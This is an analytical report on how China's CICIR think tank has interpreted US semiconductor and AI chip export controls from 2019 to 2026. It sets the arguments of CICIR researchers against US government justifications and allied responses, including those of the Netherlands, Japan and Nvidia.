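# How the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations analyses US technology and chip export controls on China

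## What CICIR is and which US measures it has commented on

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a research body in Beijing that studies foreign affairs for China's leaders, and its main subject is the United States. It has ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Since 2019 the US government has used export controls (rules on which goods and technology may go to whom) to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese companies. Companies train and run artificial intelligence on these chips, and the US government says it worries that China's military and intelligence services will use the results. CICIR's researchers have published commentary on the controls throughout this period.

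### History, size and customers

*China's International Relations Think Tanks*, David Shambaugh's 2002 survey for *The China Quarterly*, dates CICIR's start as an institute to 1965 and traces its roots to Communist intelligence work during the war with Japan. CICIR's own website gave 1980, the year that CICIR, which had until then worked out of public view, became an "open" unit whose staff could meet foreigners. According to Shambaugh, this made it easier for them to collect intelligence. CICIR was apparently the only institute of its kind to keep running, at least in part, through the Cultural Revolution, and its staff helped the leadership prepare for the visits of Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon.

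The best public count of CICIR's staff dates from 2011. *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR*, by the Open Source Center, a US intelligence office that monitored foreign media, gives a total of 380 researchers and administrators, including 150 research fellows and associate research fellows. They worked in eleven institutes and several smaller centres, mostly organised by region. None of the eleven institutes had "technology" in its name. An Institute of Information and Social Development Studies covered information security, and a centre for economic security covered science and technology among many other subjects, including grain and water. CICIR now has an institute for technology and cybersecurity, which suggests that the subject has become more important there.

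Shambaugh writes that CICIR mainly serves the Communist Party's Foreign Affairs Leading Group (since 2018 the Central Foreign Affairs Commission), where the top leaders coordinate foreign policy. According to a 2020 column in The Korea Times, Chinese scholars compete fiercely to get a policy note past the Party's central office and onto the top leader's desk, while CICIR has its own channel.

It is unclear how much influence this gives CICIR. Shambaugh thought in 2002 that CICIR's influence had declined while that of the foreign ministry's think tank had grown. The Washington think tank CSIS, which translates Chinese policy writing, credits CICIR with "significant influence" on how state and Party leaders think about foreign policy. Neither measures this influence, and Shambaugh concedes that it is hard to assess. Outsiders rarely learn what happens to reports after they are privately delivered.

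### The tie to the Ministry of State Security

Chinese media seldom mention the ministry in connection with CICIR. The Open Source Center found one clear exception, a 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. This is probably the strongest evidence of the link, because a state magazine had no obvious reason to make it up. The careers of CICIR's leaders also suggest a link, though less strongly. Geng Huichang was president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993 and became Minister of State Security in 2007. The Open Source Center looked for other senior people who had moved between the two bodies and found none. It did find that nearly half of CICIR's leaders had taught or studied at the University of International Relations, a Beijing school that premier Zhou Enlai ordered set up in 1964 to train intelligence personnel.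 According to Shambaugh, the ministry also provides most of CICIR's funding.

People disagree about whether CICIR is part of the ministry or a separate body that serves it. In 1996 and 1997 *Cheng Ming*, a Hong Kong monthly hostile to Beijing and prone to sensation, reported that CICIR was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau". The Federation of American Scientists' *Eighth Bureau*, an older reference page, also uses that label. *Chien Shao*, another Hong Kong monthly, disputed it in 2006. It reported that CICIR had been the eighth bureau of an earlier Party intelligence service, the Central Investigation Department, that its status changed when that service merged into the new ministry in 1983, and that the ministry's current Eighth Bureau follows and arrests foreign spies. More recent books on Chinese intelligence, including Alex Joske's *Spies and Lies* (2022), identify CICIR as the public face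 of the ministry's Eleventh Bureau.

The bureau number matters little for reading CICIR's articles on chips, since all of these accounts agree that CICIR does research and analysis for the ministry. Shambaugh places CICIR under both the ministry and the Party's Foreign Affairs Office. The link to the Foreign Affairs Office deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it means that CICIR's analysts write for policymakers as well as intelligence officers.

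### How to weigh a CICIR text

CICIR's most important writing is secret. Its website has said its functions include submitting research to "relevant government departments" and carrying out projects commissioned by the government, but has given almost no detail about either. *Cheng Ming* named two restricted bulletins for officials in the provinces, the army and the ministries, one on world politics issued every ten days and one of press extracts issued every three or four days. Because outsiders do not see the internal reports, any statement about what CICIR tells China's leaders about export controls is an inference from what it publishes.

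There is some reason to trust the inference. Shambaugh argues that the journals of Chinese think tanks give early warning of policy. His example is China's 2000 defence white paper, whose harsh criticism of the United States surprised many foreign analysts even though civilian and military think tanks had been publishing the same criticisms for a year. But that pattern appeared across many journals, and a single article is much weaker evidence. Shambaugh also says that analysts have had to justify existing policies, and that think tank staff carry messages to foreign audiences and try to sway them. A CICIR researcher who predicts in print that American controls will fail may believe it, but may also want Americans to believe it.

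Of the published texts, articles by a CICIR research team come closest to an institutional view, because they appear under a unit's name and no individual has to answer for them. Signed newspaper commentaries give the writer's own views and are written for the general public, within the limits of the state press. They are useful for their arguments but less useful as evidence of what CICIR as a whole has concluded.

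Outside researchers often write the papers in CICIR's journal, *Contemporary International Relations* (现代国际关系). The journal has appeared in Chinese since 1981 and monthly since 1993, and its English edition now comes out every two months. The Open Source Center reviewed the Chinese edition for June 2009 to December 2010 and found that CICIR's own researchers had written only 26 percent of the articles. Their share of the English edition was over half. Those figures are some fifteen years old and the proportions may have changed, but readers still need to check a paper's author note before attributing it to CICIR.

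CICIR also publishes work by outside scholars, who do not speak for it. Liu Jin's *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点*, in the first 2024 issue of CICIR's journal, argues that the Biden administration sorted technologies, policy tools and allies into tiers, and that high costs and reluctant companies would keep the strategy from reaching its goals. This resembles CICIR's own argument, but according to the author note, Liu is a doctoral student at Nankai University in Tianjin. The paper therefore gives some indication of what the journal's editors find acceptable, but it is not a statement of CICIR's position. The same is true of work CICIR publishes outside the journal, such as a sceptical assessment of Venezuela's oil reserves by Zha Daojiong, a professor at Peking University.

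Most of the CICIR analysis of export controls discussed below is credited to Li Yan (李艳), Li Zheng (李峥) or the research team of the technology and cybersecurity institute. Li Yan writes on technology and cyber policy, and the Chinese characters are needed for identification because the romanised name is common. Li Zheng works at the Institute of American Studies, which covers US policy and US-China relations.

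### The US measures, 2019 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a 2025 law review article by Dan Steinfeld, explains its main tools. The Entity List names organisations that may not receive specified US goods or technology without a licence, and BIS can add a name without first inviting public comment. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad if the maker used American technology, equipment or software. Exporters who apply for a licence will probably be refused if BIS applies a "presumption of denial", but they have a real chance under "case-by-case review".

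BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List in May 2019. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to it, but foreign factories could still make its chips. BIS restricted those factories in 2020. By August, the foreign direct product rule covered items of any origin that contained US technology and were bound for Huawei products, with a presumption of denial for licence applications covering essentially anything relevant to 5G networks. In December 2020 BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and applied a presumption of denial to items needed only for chips at 10 nanometres or below, the more advanced generations. Steinfeld considers this the most explicit step until then in treating China's access to advanced chips as a security threat in itself.

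The CHIPS Act of August 2022 is a subsidy law that provides $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. It belongs on the list because companies that take the money must accept limits on expanding in China.

On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from restricting named companies to restricting China as a whole. In Steinfeld's reading, these rules (the October 2022 controls) amounted to an embargo on supplying Chinese firms with technology for making or developing advanced chips and supercomputers. They also barred Americans from supporting chip production at certain plants in China. Foreign companies with factories in China could still apply for licences case by case. Within days, US equipment suppliers had stopped installing machines in Chinese factories and pulled out their workers.

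Two rounds of tightening followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which shares the opening words of its title with the 2022 rule and is easy to confuse with it, came out in October 2023. It widened the technical definitions, so that more chips needed a licence, and closed loopholes. Liu notes that even the RTX 4090, a chip Nvidia sold for computer games, had to leave the Chinese market. In December 2024 BIS added more than 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on, along with chip design software. It also claimed jurisdiction over a wide range of foreign-made chipmaking equipment with any American content at all. (The Netherlands and Japan have controls of their own on such equipment.)

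The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, creating a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and the first US controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. It never operated. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the rule's requirements. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to the firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

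The next change loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, moving the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips must first pass through the United States for laboratory testing. They would presumably incur a 25 percent import tariff there, according to the Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026).

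That left Chinese companies operating outside China. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance clarifying that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located (Quartz, 2026). But a company can also rent computing power in someone else's data centre without taking delivery of a chip. The rule BIS filed on 16 November 2026 addresses this.

News reports use different names for that rule, which took effect on 19 November. Its official title is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The agency's press release, dated a day before the filing, is headed *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), which reported the Chinese foreign ministry's protest, took its wording from the press release. "Super intelligence" here means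 ordinary AI, because a US executive order replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence".

It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to rate chips. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk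 that they will end up in China, but exempts US-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS gave up eighteen months earlier. Data centres that were already selling Chinese companies computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

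## What CICIR says the United States is trying to achieve

CICIR's writers agree that the US government wants to slow China's technological rise. They disagree about how much it will sacrifice to do so, and their explanations have shifted as the measures changed.

### Huawei and decoupling, 2018 to 2020

Li Zheng wrote about Huawei several times in 2019 and 2020, always under his own name. Comparable articles by his colleagues or by a CICIR research team are hard to find, so the early account comes mostly from him.

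Li had made the basic claim in 2018, in a Chinese article that Segal (2019) quotes in *Seizing Core Technologies*. He called technology the "last barrier" the United States could put in China's way, and wrote that the United States aimed to "systematically and comprehensively curb" the growth of China's technology industry. Segal, who directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that almost all Chinese officials and academics thought the same. Most denied that Chinese industrial policy or theft of intellectual property had provoked the United States, and instead blamed American decline and "panic" about China's progress in fields such as 5G.

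By March 2019 Li was drawing a line between President Trump and the American supporters of what he called a "tech cold-war". In *Is the Technology Cold-War a Dead End?* (2019) he wrote that the supporters wanted to deny China advanced American and European technology during a new technological revolution, and thought this was their last chance to do it. Trump, however, had just said that he hoped to win by competing and that he might settle the Huawei question in trade talks. This is some of the best evidence for CICIR's general view. If Huawei endangers national security, it is odd to offer to bargain over it. (The Justice Department did not bargain. It had indicted Huawei in January 2019 and added racketeering charges a year later.)

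The United States put Huawei on the Entity List that May. According to the summary on the website China-US Focus, Li responded that the attack opened the door to a long-term "decoupling" of Chinese and American cyberspace. Decoupling means deliberately cutting the trade, investment and research ties between two economies.

His view of how determined the Americans were then fluctuated. In July the Commerce Department said it would license some sales to Huawei. In *Conditionally lifting Huawei's ban gives off unclear signal* (2019), a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Li concluded that the pressure had failed and that the US government was looking for "a smarter approach". He correctly pointed out that the Entity List "does not mean an embargo". Five weeks later a ban on federal purchases from Huawei and other Chinese companies took effect. In *New U.S. ban to start fresh round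 of crackdown on Chinese tech* (2019), he wrote that the government no longer seemed to care about the harm to American companies and might go on to target every Chinese company. He thought the White House partly wanted a bargaining chip for the trade talks. He also thought it had exceeded the law, which he said barred only the military from buying Chinese equipment. In fact, section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act applies to every executive agency.

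Li's fullest explanation of decoupling appeared in CICIR's journal in January 2020. According to the summary in *Mind the Gap* (Hoyle 2021), a survey of Chinese academic writing on the subject, Li argued that China's lead in 5G had given the United States a "small-scale 'Sputnik shock'", like the one it got when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In Li's account, the US government also worried that China's government could invest heavily in risky technologies such as 5G and artificial intelligence, while it could not order private investors to do the same. And since the Cold War, invention had moved from the military to private companies, which allowed China to legally obtain technology with both civilian and military uses. The United States therefore made resetting export controls a priority.

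That last point comes closer to the US government's case than anything else Li wrote about Huawei. He insisted that China broke no laws, but accepted that civilian sales can transfer military technology and that this worries the Americans. He still thought decoupling was a mistake. In his view, its supporters held an "idealized assumption" that it would weaken China's innovation and help America's, when America's main advantage was its openness to foreign technology, workers and capital.

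By October 2020 Li was describing a harsher American policy. The State Department's "Clean Network" plan called for removing Chinese companies from American phone networks, app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables. In *Keeping One's Head in the Tech Arena* (2020), Li said the plan targeted all of China "indiscriminately". He called the treatment of Huawei "digital decapitation", a term he linked to *The New York Times* for when a government that dominates a field of technology cuts off a company's key supplies and finance. He gave three reasons for this shift in policy: the United States had neglected basic research, so its lead was shrinking; governments everywhere had started to put information security ahead of commerce; and it was easier to beat a competitor by limiting its innovation and foreign markets than by innovating more.

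### Biden and the CHIPS Act

In May 2022 Li wrote in the *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, that the Biden administration had learned from Trump's failures. According to his article, *美国调整科技遏华策略值得关注* (2022) (roughly, "America's adjusted strategy for containing Chinese technology deserves attention"), the administration now accepted that it could not crush China's technological rise. Li wrote that it also accepted that decoupling would not work in the short term, because American companies and universities thought it would make them less competitive. In his account, it no longer believed that export controls could hold China at a fixed stage of development, since a country can leap ahead in a new field such as quantum computing.

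In Li's account, the administration had put off the decisive moment and turned to strengthening the United States at home. It kept up the pressure on Chinese companies in key fields, but it also tried to attract foreign scientists, helped friendly countries take over Chinese production and prepared to subsidise American industry. Li said the chip subsidies then before Congress set a precedent for the United States to use industrial policy openly as a weapon in a contest between whole systems. He expected the contest to have no clear winner, unlike the space race with the Soviet Union or the dispute with Japan over semiconductors.

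Li was right about the subsidies, which became law that August as the CHIPS Act, but wrong that the Americans had given up on holding China back. The October 2022 controls came five months after he wrote. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* quotes the explanation given by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in certain technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS concluded that the rules aimed to slow China's development dramatically, "if not freeze" it.

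### Li Yan on the security narrative

The US government says these controls protect national security. Two days after they were tightened in October 2023, Li Yan argued in *看清美芯片出口管制背后的路数* ("seeing through the pattern behind America's chip export controls") that it always says this first and acts afterwards. Li Yan (2023) asks readers to look beyond the technical details of each rule, the "moves" (招数), to the thinking that connects them (路数).

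In Li Yan's account, US officials prepare opinion at home and abroad for each important measure by releasing information through the media and think tanks. They began by warning that China was using new technologies to overtake the United States. When artificial intelligence took off, they warned that China would use it to make a military leap. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, then presented the October 2023 rules as a way to keep chips from military use. Li Yan regards this as a respectable cover for damaging Chinese industry, and concludes that the contest over narrative is an important part of the technology war.

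The sequence is real, but it proves little, because a government that sincerely feared Chinese military AI would also publish warnings, brief journalists and then act. To show that the warnings are a pretext, Li Yan would need evidence that officials said something different in private, or that a rule did not fit the danger they described. The article offers neither. Its argument about double standards is stronger. Li Yan asks why, if advanced technology in a rival's hands is a threat, other countries should not worry most about the United States, which has the most of it. The argument about narrative also applies to the article itself, which takes part in the contest it describes by calling American security claims a cover story in the *Global Times*.

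Li Yan also observes that the US government keeps adjusting its controls as it sees their effects, adding names to the Entity List and changing the technical thresholds, and that every adjustment up to the time of writing was meant to tighten the controls. Li Yan thinks some adjustment is inevitable, because nobody knows how a new technology will be used and because China responds to each measure. Unusually for this literature, Li Yan admits that nobody can yet say accurately how well the controls work.

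### Li Zheng's three points and the long stalemate

Two months later, in late December 2023, Li Zheng (2023) offered a more detailed reading of how the Americans adjust, in *美国对华“芯片战”或进入长期相持状态* ("America's 'chip war' on China may be entering a long stalemate"). Raimondo had by then promised the "strongest" action in response to Chinese advances in chipmaking, and her department had announced a survey of American dependence on older Chinese chips. The paper makes three points about what the US government wants.

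Li thinks chips are very important but not the core US target. Other commentators consider them central to the whole contest because AI, servers and electric cars all depend on them. Li argues that the US government has restricted chips gradually, with long transition periods and exemptions, but has imposed blanket restrictions on investment and frontier technology. He infers that the Biden administration is competing with China's whole technological system and does not want to take drastic, expensive action over one industry.

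This is the weakest of the three, because the October 2022 rules were not gradual for Chinese companies. According to CSIS, they forced at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip companies, all US citizens, to choose between their jobs and their citizenship or residence status. The leniency Li noticed was real, but it mostly benefited companies from US partners. TSMC of Taiwan and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix got one-year licences to keep operating in China.

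Li also argues that the US government sets its pace by China's. He borrows the American military's term "pacing challenge", which means a rival whose progress you use to measure your own. American media treat chips as the test of whether the whole China policy is working, so officials cannot ignore a Chinese breakthrough even when they would rather not overreact. Li expected them to answer each new advance with a new restriction to raise the cost of Chinese research. The large additions of December 2024 fit this forecast fairly well. His main example, the October 2023 rules, fits it less well, because he describes them as a response to American companies that had customised their chips to get around the limits, rather than to a Chinese advance.

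Last, Li says the Americans put making their chip supply resilient ahead of replacing Chinese chips. In the long run they want to be able to do without Chinese chips in an emergency. But the recent global chip shortage had shown how fragile supply was, American industry still needed Chinese suppliers, and American chip companies still needed Chinese customers. As evidence of the aim of resilience, Li says both parties supported the CHIPS Act because it would build factories at home. He adds that Congress, under pressure from companies, had dropped harsh supply-chain checks from its latest defence authorisation act and given priority to keeping CHIPS Act construction on schedule. As evidence of the aim of replacement, he cites section 5949, which he says gives defence suppliers five years to stop buying chips from certain Chinese companies. He concludes that replacement will stay confined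 to defence and other sensitive fields.

Li wrongly places section 5949 in the act that Biden signed on 22 December 2023. It belongs to the previous year's act, and it restricts purchases by every federal agency. The United States had therefore started earlier, and gone further beyond defence, than Li says.

From these points Li forecasts a "long stalemate" (长期相持). He writes that Chinese progress is gradually leading the US government to accept that it may not win outright. Chinese readers would probably recognise the word 相持 from Mao Zedong's *On Protracted War* (1938), which uses it for the middle stage of a long war, when the stronger side can no longer advance and the weaker side prepares its counter-offensive. The word makes stalemate sound like progress, although Li's forecast is cautious and he does not mention Mao.

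### The 2025 account: 开源 and 截流

In May 2025, days after BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, the research team of CICIR's technology and cybersecurity institute (2025) gave a broader explanation, reducing US policy on AI to two terms, 开源 (*kaiyuan*) and 截流 (*jieliu*). 开源 literally means opening up a spring, and the team defines it as spreading American technology widely so that American AI has room to grow. 截流 means damming a stream, and the team defines it as suppressing China's voice in global AI and cutting off the spread of Chinese AI. The newsletter Sinocism translates the terms as "open source" and "diversion", which is misleading. 开源 is the usual Chinese word for open-source software, but the team does not use it in that sense.

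The pair is a pun on 开源节流, common household advice to bring in more and spend less. The team replaced 节 ("economise") with 截 ("cut off"), which sounds the same. In this account, the United States is opening markets for itself and closing them to China to create a "de-Sinicised" global AI ecosystem.

This explains why the government would drop a rule that restricted chip exports, since the rule got in the way of 开源. According to the team, the Trump administration and companies such as Nvidia thought it would burden American exporters, damage cooperation with allies and push some countries towards China. BIS's promise of a simpler rule that "ensures American AI dominance", quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, supports this reading. So does a later programme, in which the US Commerce Department invited groups of companies in March 2026 to propose exports of complete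 American AI packages. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the programme as half of a "dual-track" policy, alongside tighter control of chips.

As evidence of 截流, the team cites guidance that BIS issued on the same day as the announcement. The team quotes BIS as warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. The legal basis is presumably the foreign direct product rule. In practice, the warning discourages other countries from buying a Chinese product, and it is hard to see how that keeps American chips away from China's army. The compliance data company Kharon also read the three guidance documents as aimed more narrowly at China than the worldwide rule had been.

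The team presents all this as the start of a "Trump 2.0" era, which exaggerates the break. The Biden rule had also tried to combine controlling technology with promoting American products and gaining bargaining power over other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The two administrations disagreed about how much weight to give each aim.

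### The US government's case

The United States bases its case for the controls on the fact that the same chips have civilian and military uses. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* quotes a summary in which BIS said the October 2022 rules restricted China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Supercomputers and AI systems run on these chips, and US officials fear that a country that took the lead in those technologies would gain a military advantage over the United States.

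Export controls used to deal with this by allowing sales to civilian companies but not to armies. US officials say that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" has made that separation impossible. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, made this argument most fully in *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (2020). He argued that the policy aims to remove all barriers between China's civilian and military sectors, by coercion if necessary, so a promise from a civilian buyer is worth little. He listed Huawei's customers and partners as including the army's General Staff Department, its missile force, a research institute that had worked on nuclear submarines, and the Ministry of State Security, which CICIR serves. The US government therefore abolished a licence exception for civilian buyers in China.

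Defenders of US policy can also argue that a government trying to cripple Chinese industry in general would have started with older chips. The October 2022 limits on chipmaking equipment applied to processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, and to comparably advanced memory. CSIS reports that chip companies expected little effect on China's strength in older chips, which go into cars, household electronics and many weapons. Ford adds that a company on the Entity List can still receive goods under licence.

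CICIR's writers hardly engage with any of this. None of the three *Global Times* articles discusses whether the Chinese military uses, or wants, the chips in question. Hoyle also found "limited engagement or genuine consideration of US concerns" in Chinese journals generally. Li Zheng's 2020 remark about dual-use technology is the closest to an exception.

### Where the accounts conflict

Both sides accept that the United States wants China to remain behind in advanced chips. They disagree about whether military danger is the reason or an excuse, and the disagreement is largely about military-civil fusion. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) quotes the stated purpose of the October 2022 rule, which is to restrict the ability of the People's Republic of China, rather than its army specifically, to obtain advanced computing chips. A rule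 for the whole country is about as narrow as a workable rule can be if Chinese companies really do hand over whatever the army asks for, but it is much wider than the danger if they mostly do not.

American officials have weakened their case by citing more than military danger. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" sets no point at which China would be far enough behind. Raimondo, in an interview that CSIS quotes, called the rules defensive but also said they would "prevent China from getting to the next step". Ford's paper treats China's pursuit of market share as a security threat in itself, because Chinese strategists count economic weight as part of national power. On that view, protecting security differs little from holding back a competitor, which is roughly what CICIR accuses the United States of doing. The 2025 promise of "AI dominance" goes even further.

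The military argument explains why the controls began with AI chips and supercomputers, and CICIR has no good alternative explanation. But it does not explain the campaign against Huawei's sales in third countries or Trump's offer to bargain over the company. The policy did not restrict most of the chip trade, so "containment" is too strong a word for it, though "targeted" also stopped being accurate some time before 2025.

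CICIR's researchers also disagree about how far the United States means to go. Li Zheng usually describes a government that weighs the drawbacks of its controls. Li's *What Tech Policy Might Look Like Under Trump 2.0* (January 2025) predicted tighter export controls but suggested that Trump's pragmatism might ease the pressure in some sectors. Four months later, the research team saw an attempt to shut Chinese AI out of the world market and expected controls only to tighten. Both texts are about Trump, so the change of president does not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that Li studies American politics, where lobbying and compromise are easy to see, while the team was reading newly published rules. Later events partly support both views. BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, while its November rule on remote access restricted chip supplies to data centres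 that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

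## Whether American companies and allies will sustain the controls

Export controls fail if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The second half of Li Yan's October 2023 *Global Times* article discusses this problem and gives CICIR's clearest published reasons for expecting the chip controls to weaken.

### Li Yan's argument

Li Yan, who signed the article as a research fellow at CICIR, notes that the chip industry is an "ecosystem" of many suppliers, so when one stops selling, a buyer can look for another. The US government therefore needs the help of the large technology companies, because they own the technology, set the standards and shape the market. It also needs its allies' help, because their companies could otherwise sell China what American companies may not. In Li Yan's account, US officials understood this long ago and therefore keep trying to make American controls multilateral.

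In CICIR's analysis, neither American companies nor US allies fully share the US government's aims. Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm resent the controls, partly because they lose sales. Li Yan adds that these companies know the industry best and fear that the policy will backfire by speeding up the growth of a rival ecosystem that the United States might not be able to stay ahead of. Allies have their own economic interests and relations with China, so they do not want merely to serve American strategy. Li Yan concludes that China can gain the initiative if it keeps its nerve, relies on its own technology and stays open to cooperation.

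Americans who favoured the controls also accepted the first step of the argument. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimated that China would probably need decades to replace American chipmaking equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. If those countries had filled the gap, American companies would have lost revenue and faced stronger competitors, and the controls would have had almost no effect on China's military technology.

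The conclusion is harder to test, because "not fully" fits almost anything short of complete compliance. It would be more useful to claim that allies and companies will leave large enough gaps in the controls for China to keep buying what it needs. Li Yan also omits some inconvenient evidence by not mentioning Japan or the Netherlands, which had both introduced new controls on chipmaking equipment by October 2023.

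### The Netherlands and Japan

The argument about allies had looked stronger eleven months earlier. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said twice in one week that her country would not simply copy the new American rules. The *Global Times* asked Chinese experts what this meant. Its report by Yu Chaofan and colleagues, *荷兰拒绝照搬美对华禁令* (roughly, "the Netherlands refuses to copy America's ban on China", 2022), quotes Dong Yifan, whom it identifies as a scholar at CICIR's Europe institute.

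Dong said that American policy was splitting up markets and innovation, had "kidnapped" other countries, and would hurt the United States and all its allies. He argued that Europe, suffering from high inflation and an energy crisis, needed China's market and suppliers to avoid recession. European and American interests therefore conflicted, in his view, and the two sides were bargaining over whether to suppress China together. Dong did not predict that the Netherlands would hold out. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator quoted in the same report with no stated link to CICIR, came closer, saying that European companies neither would nor could give up China. Comparable comments by CICIR's Japan specialists are hard to find, although the United States needed Japan nearly as much.

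The dispute was about lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government had stopped licensing their export to China in 2019. ASML could still sell China the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Its sales to China in 2021 were €2.7 billion, or 14.7 percent of its total sales.

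Two months after Dong's comments, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls. None of the three governments published the terms, and some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding" because the details had not been settled. Sources told CSIS that the two countries had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from selling China substitutes for the American equipment it could no longer buy. CSIS inferred that the restrictions would cover EUV machines and the most capable of the older DUV machines, "immersion" models that print through a thin layer of water.

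Japan's rules, which took effect on 23 July 2023, required licences for 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for cleaning silicon wafers, depositing thin films, etching and lithography. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September. According to *The European front of the war over microchips*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, they would stop ASML from selling China three of its four DUV systems, although ASML said it could keep shipping until the end of the year. Neither government named China as the target.

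The fourth system, the NXT:1980Di, stayed on sale. OSW expected Chinese factories to use it for chips at 28 nanometres, a generation common in cars and some phones. But Huawei and SMIC found they could make much more advanced chips on this class of machine by printing each layer in several passes. The online magazine Domino Theory reported in September 2024 that China was making its most advanced chips on machines of this kind, which its companies had stockpiled before the controls covered them. Chinese imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment had already risen by 64.8 percent in the first seven months of 2023. This is good evidence for the stronger version of Li Yan's argument, because the allies joined the controls late and with narrow rules at first, and Chinese companies used the time to buy equipment.

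The United States closed part of the gap in October 2023 by claiming authority over the 1970i and 1980i machines because they contain American technology. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced nearly identical controls. ASML said this only changed which government it had to ask for a licence. The Dutch government then clarified that its controls also applied to spare parts and software updates, which American rules had not clearly covered. Machines used for multiple passes need constant maintenance, so controlling parts and updates probably mattered more than changing which government issued the licences.

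CICIR's writers underestimate two reasons why the Dutch went along with the controls. First, the US government can act without their consent. Domino Theory cites several reports that Washington had threatened to use the foreign direct product rule to regulate ASML's servicing. By writing its own controls, the Dutch government at least kept the licensing decisions. Second, the Netherlands had security worries of its own. According to OSW, Dutch intelligence services called China the biggest threat to the country's technological position, and ASML had reported several data leaks and espionage incidents since 2015. Schreinemacher had named national security alongside economic interests in November 2022. Li Yan and Dong discuss only what allies would lose by joining, and not why an ally might want the controls for itself.

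By late 2026 the Dutch were again resisting US pressure. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press allies to bring their equipment controls into line with American ones or face US restrictions, and would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He feared that the bill could end ASML's business in China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a *Global Times* article that draws on Reuters, adds that the minister was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill and might consider countermeasures if it passed. The bill's supporters in Congress hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill in December.

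Dependence on the Chinese market does not explain the Dutch position very well. If it did, the Dutch should have resisted harder in 2024, when they extended their controls and China provided 49 percent of ASML's sales, according to Domino Theory. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent in 2026, a year of record sales. The comparison is imperfect because the MATCH Act goes much further than the 2024 rules did, but Sjoerdsma's complaint is largely about who decides on the controls. He has not proposed dropping those the Netherlands already has.

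### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Li Yan was right that American companies disliked the controls. Nvidia first responded by designing slower versions of its best processors that complied with the controls, which it sold in China after October 2022. When the October 2023 rules restricted those too, it designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

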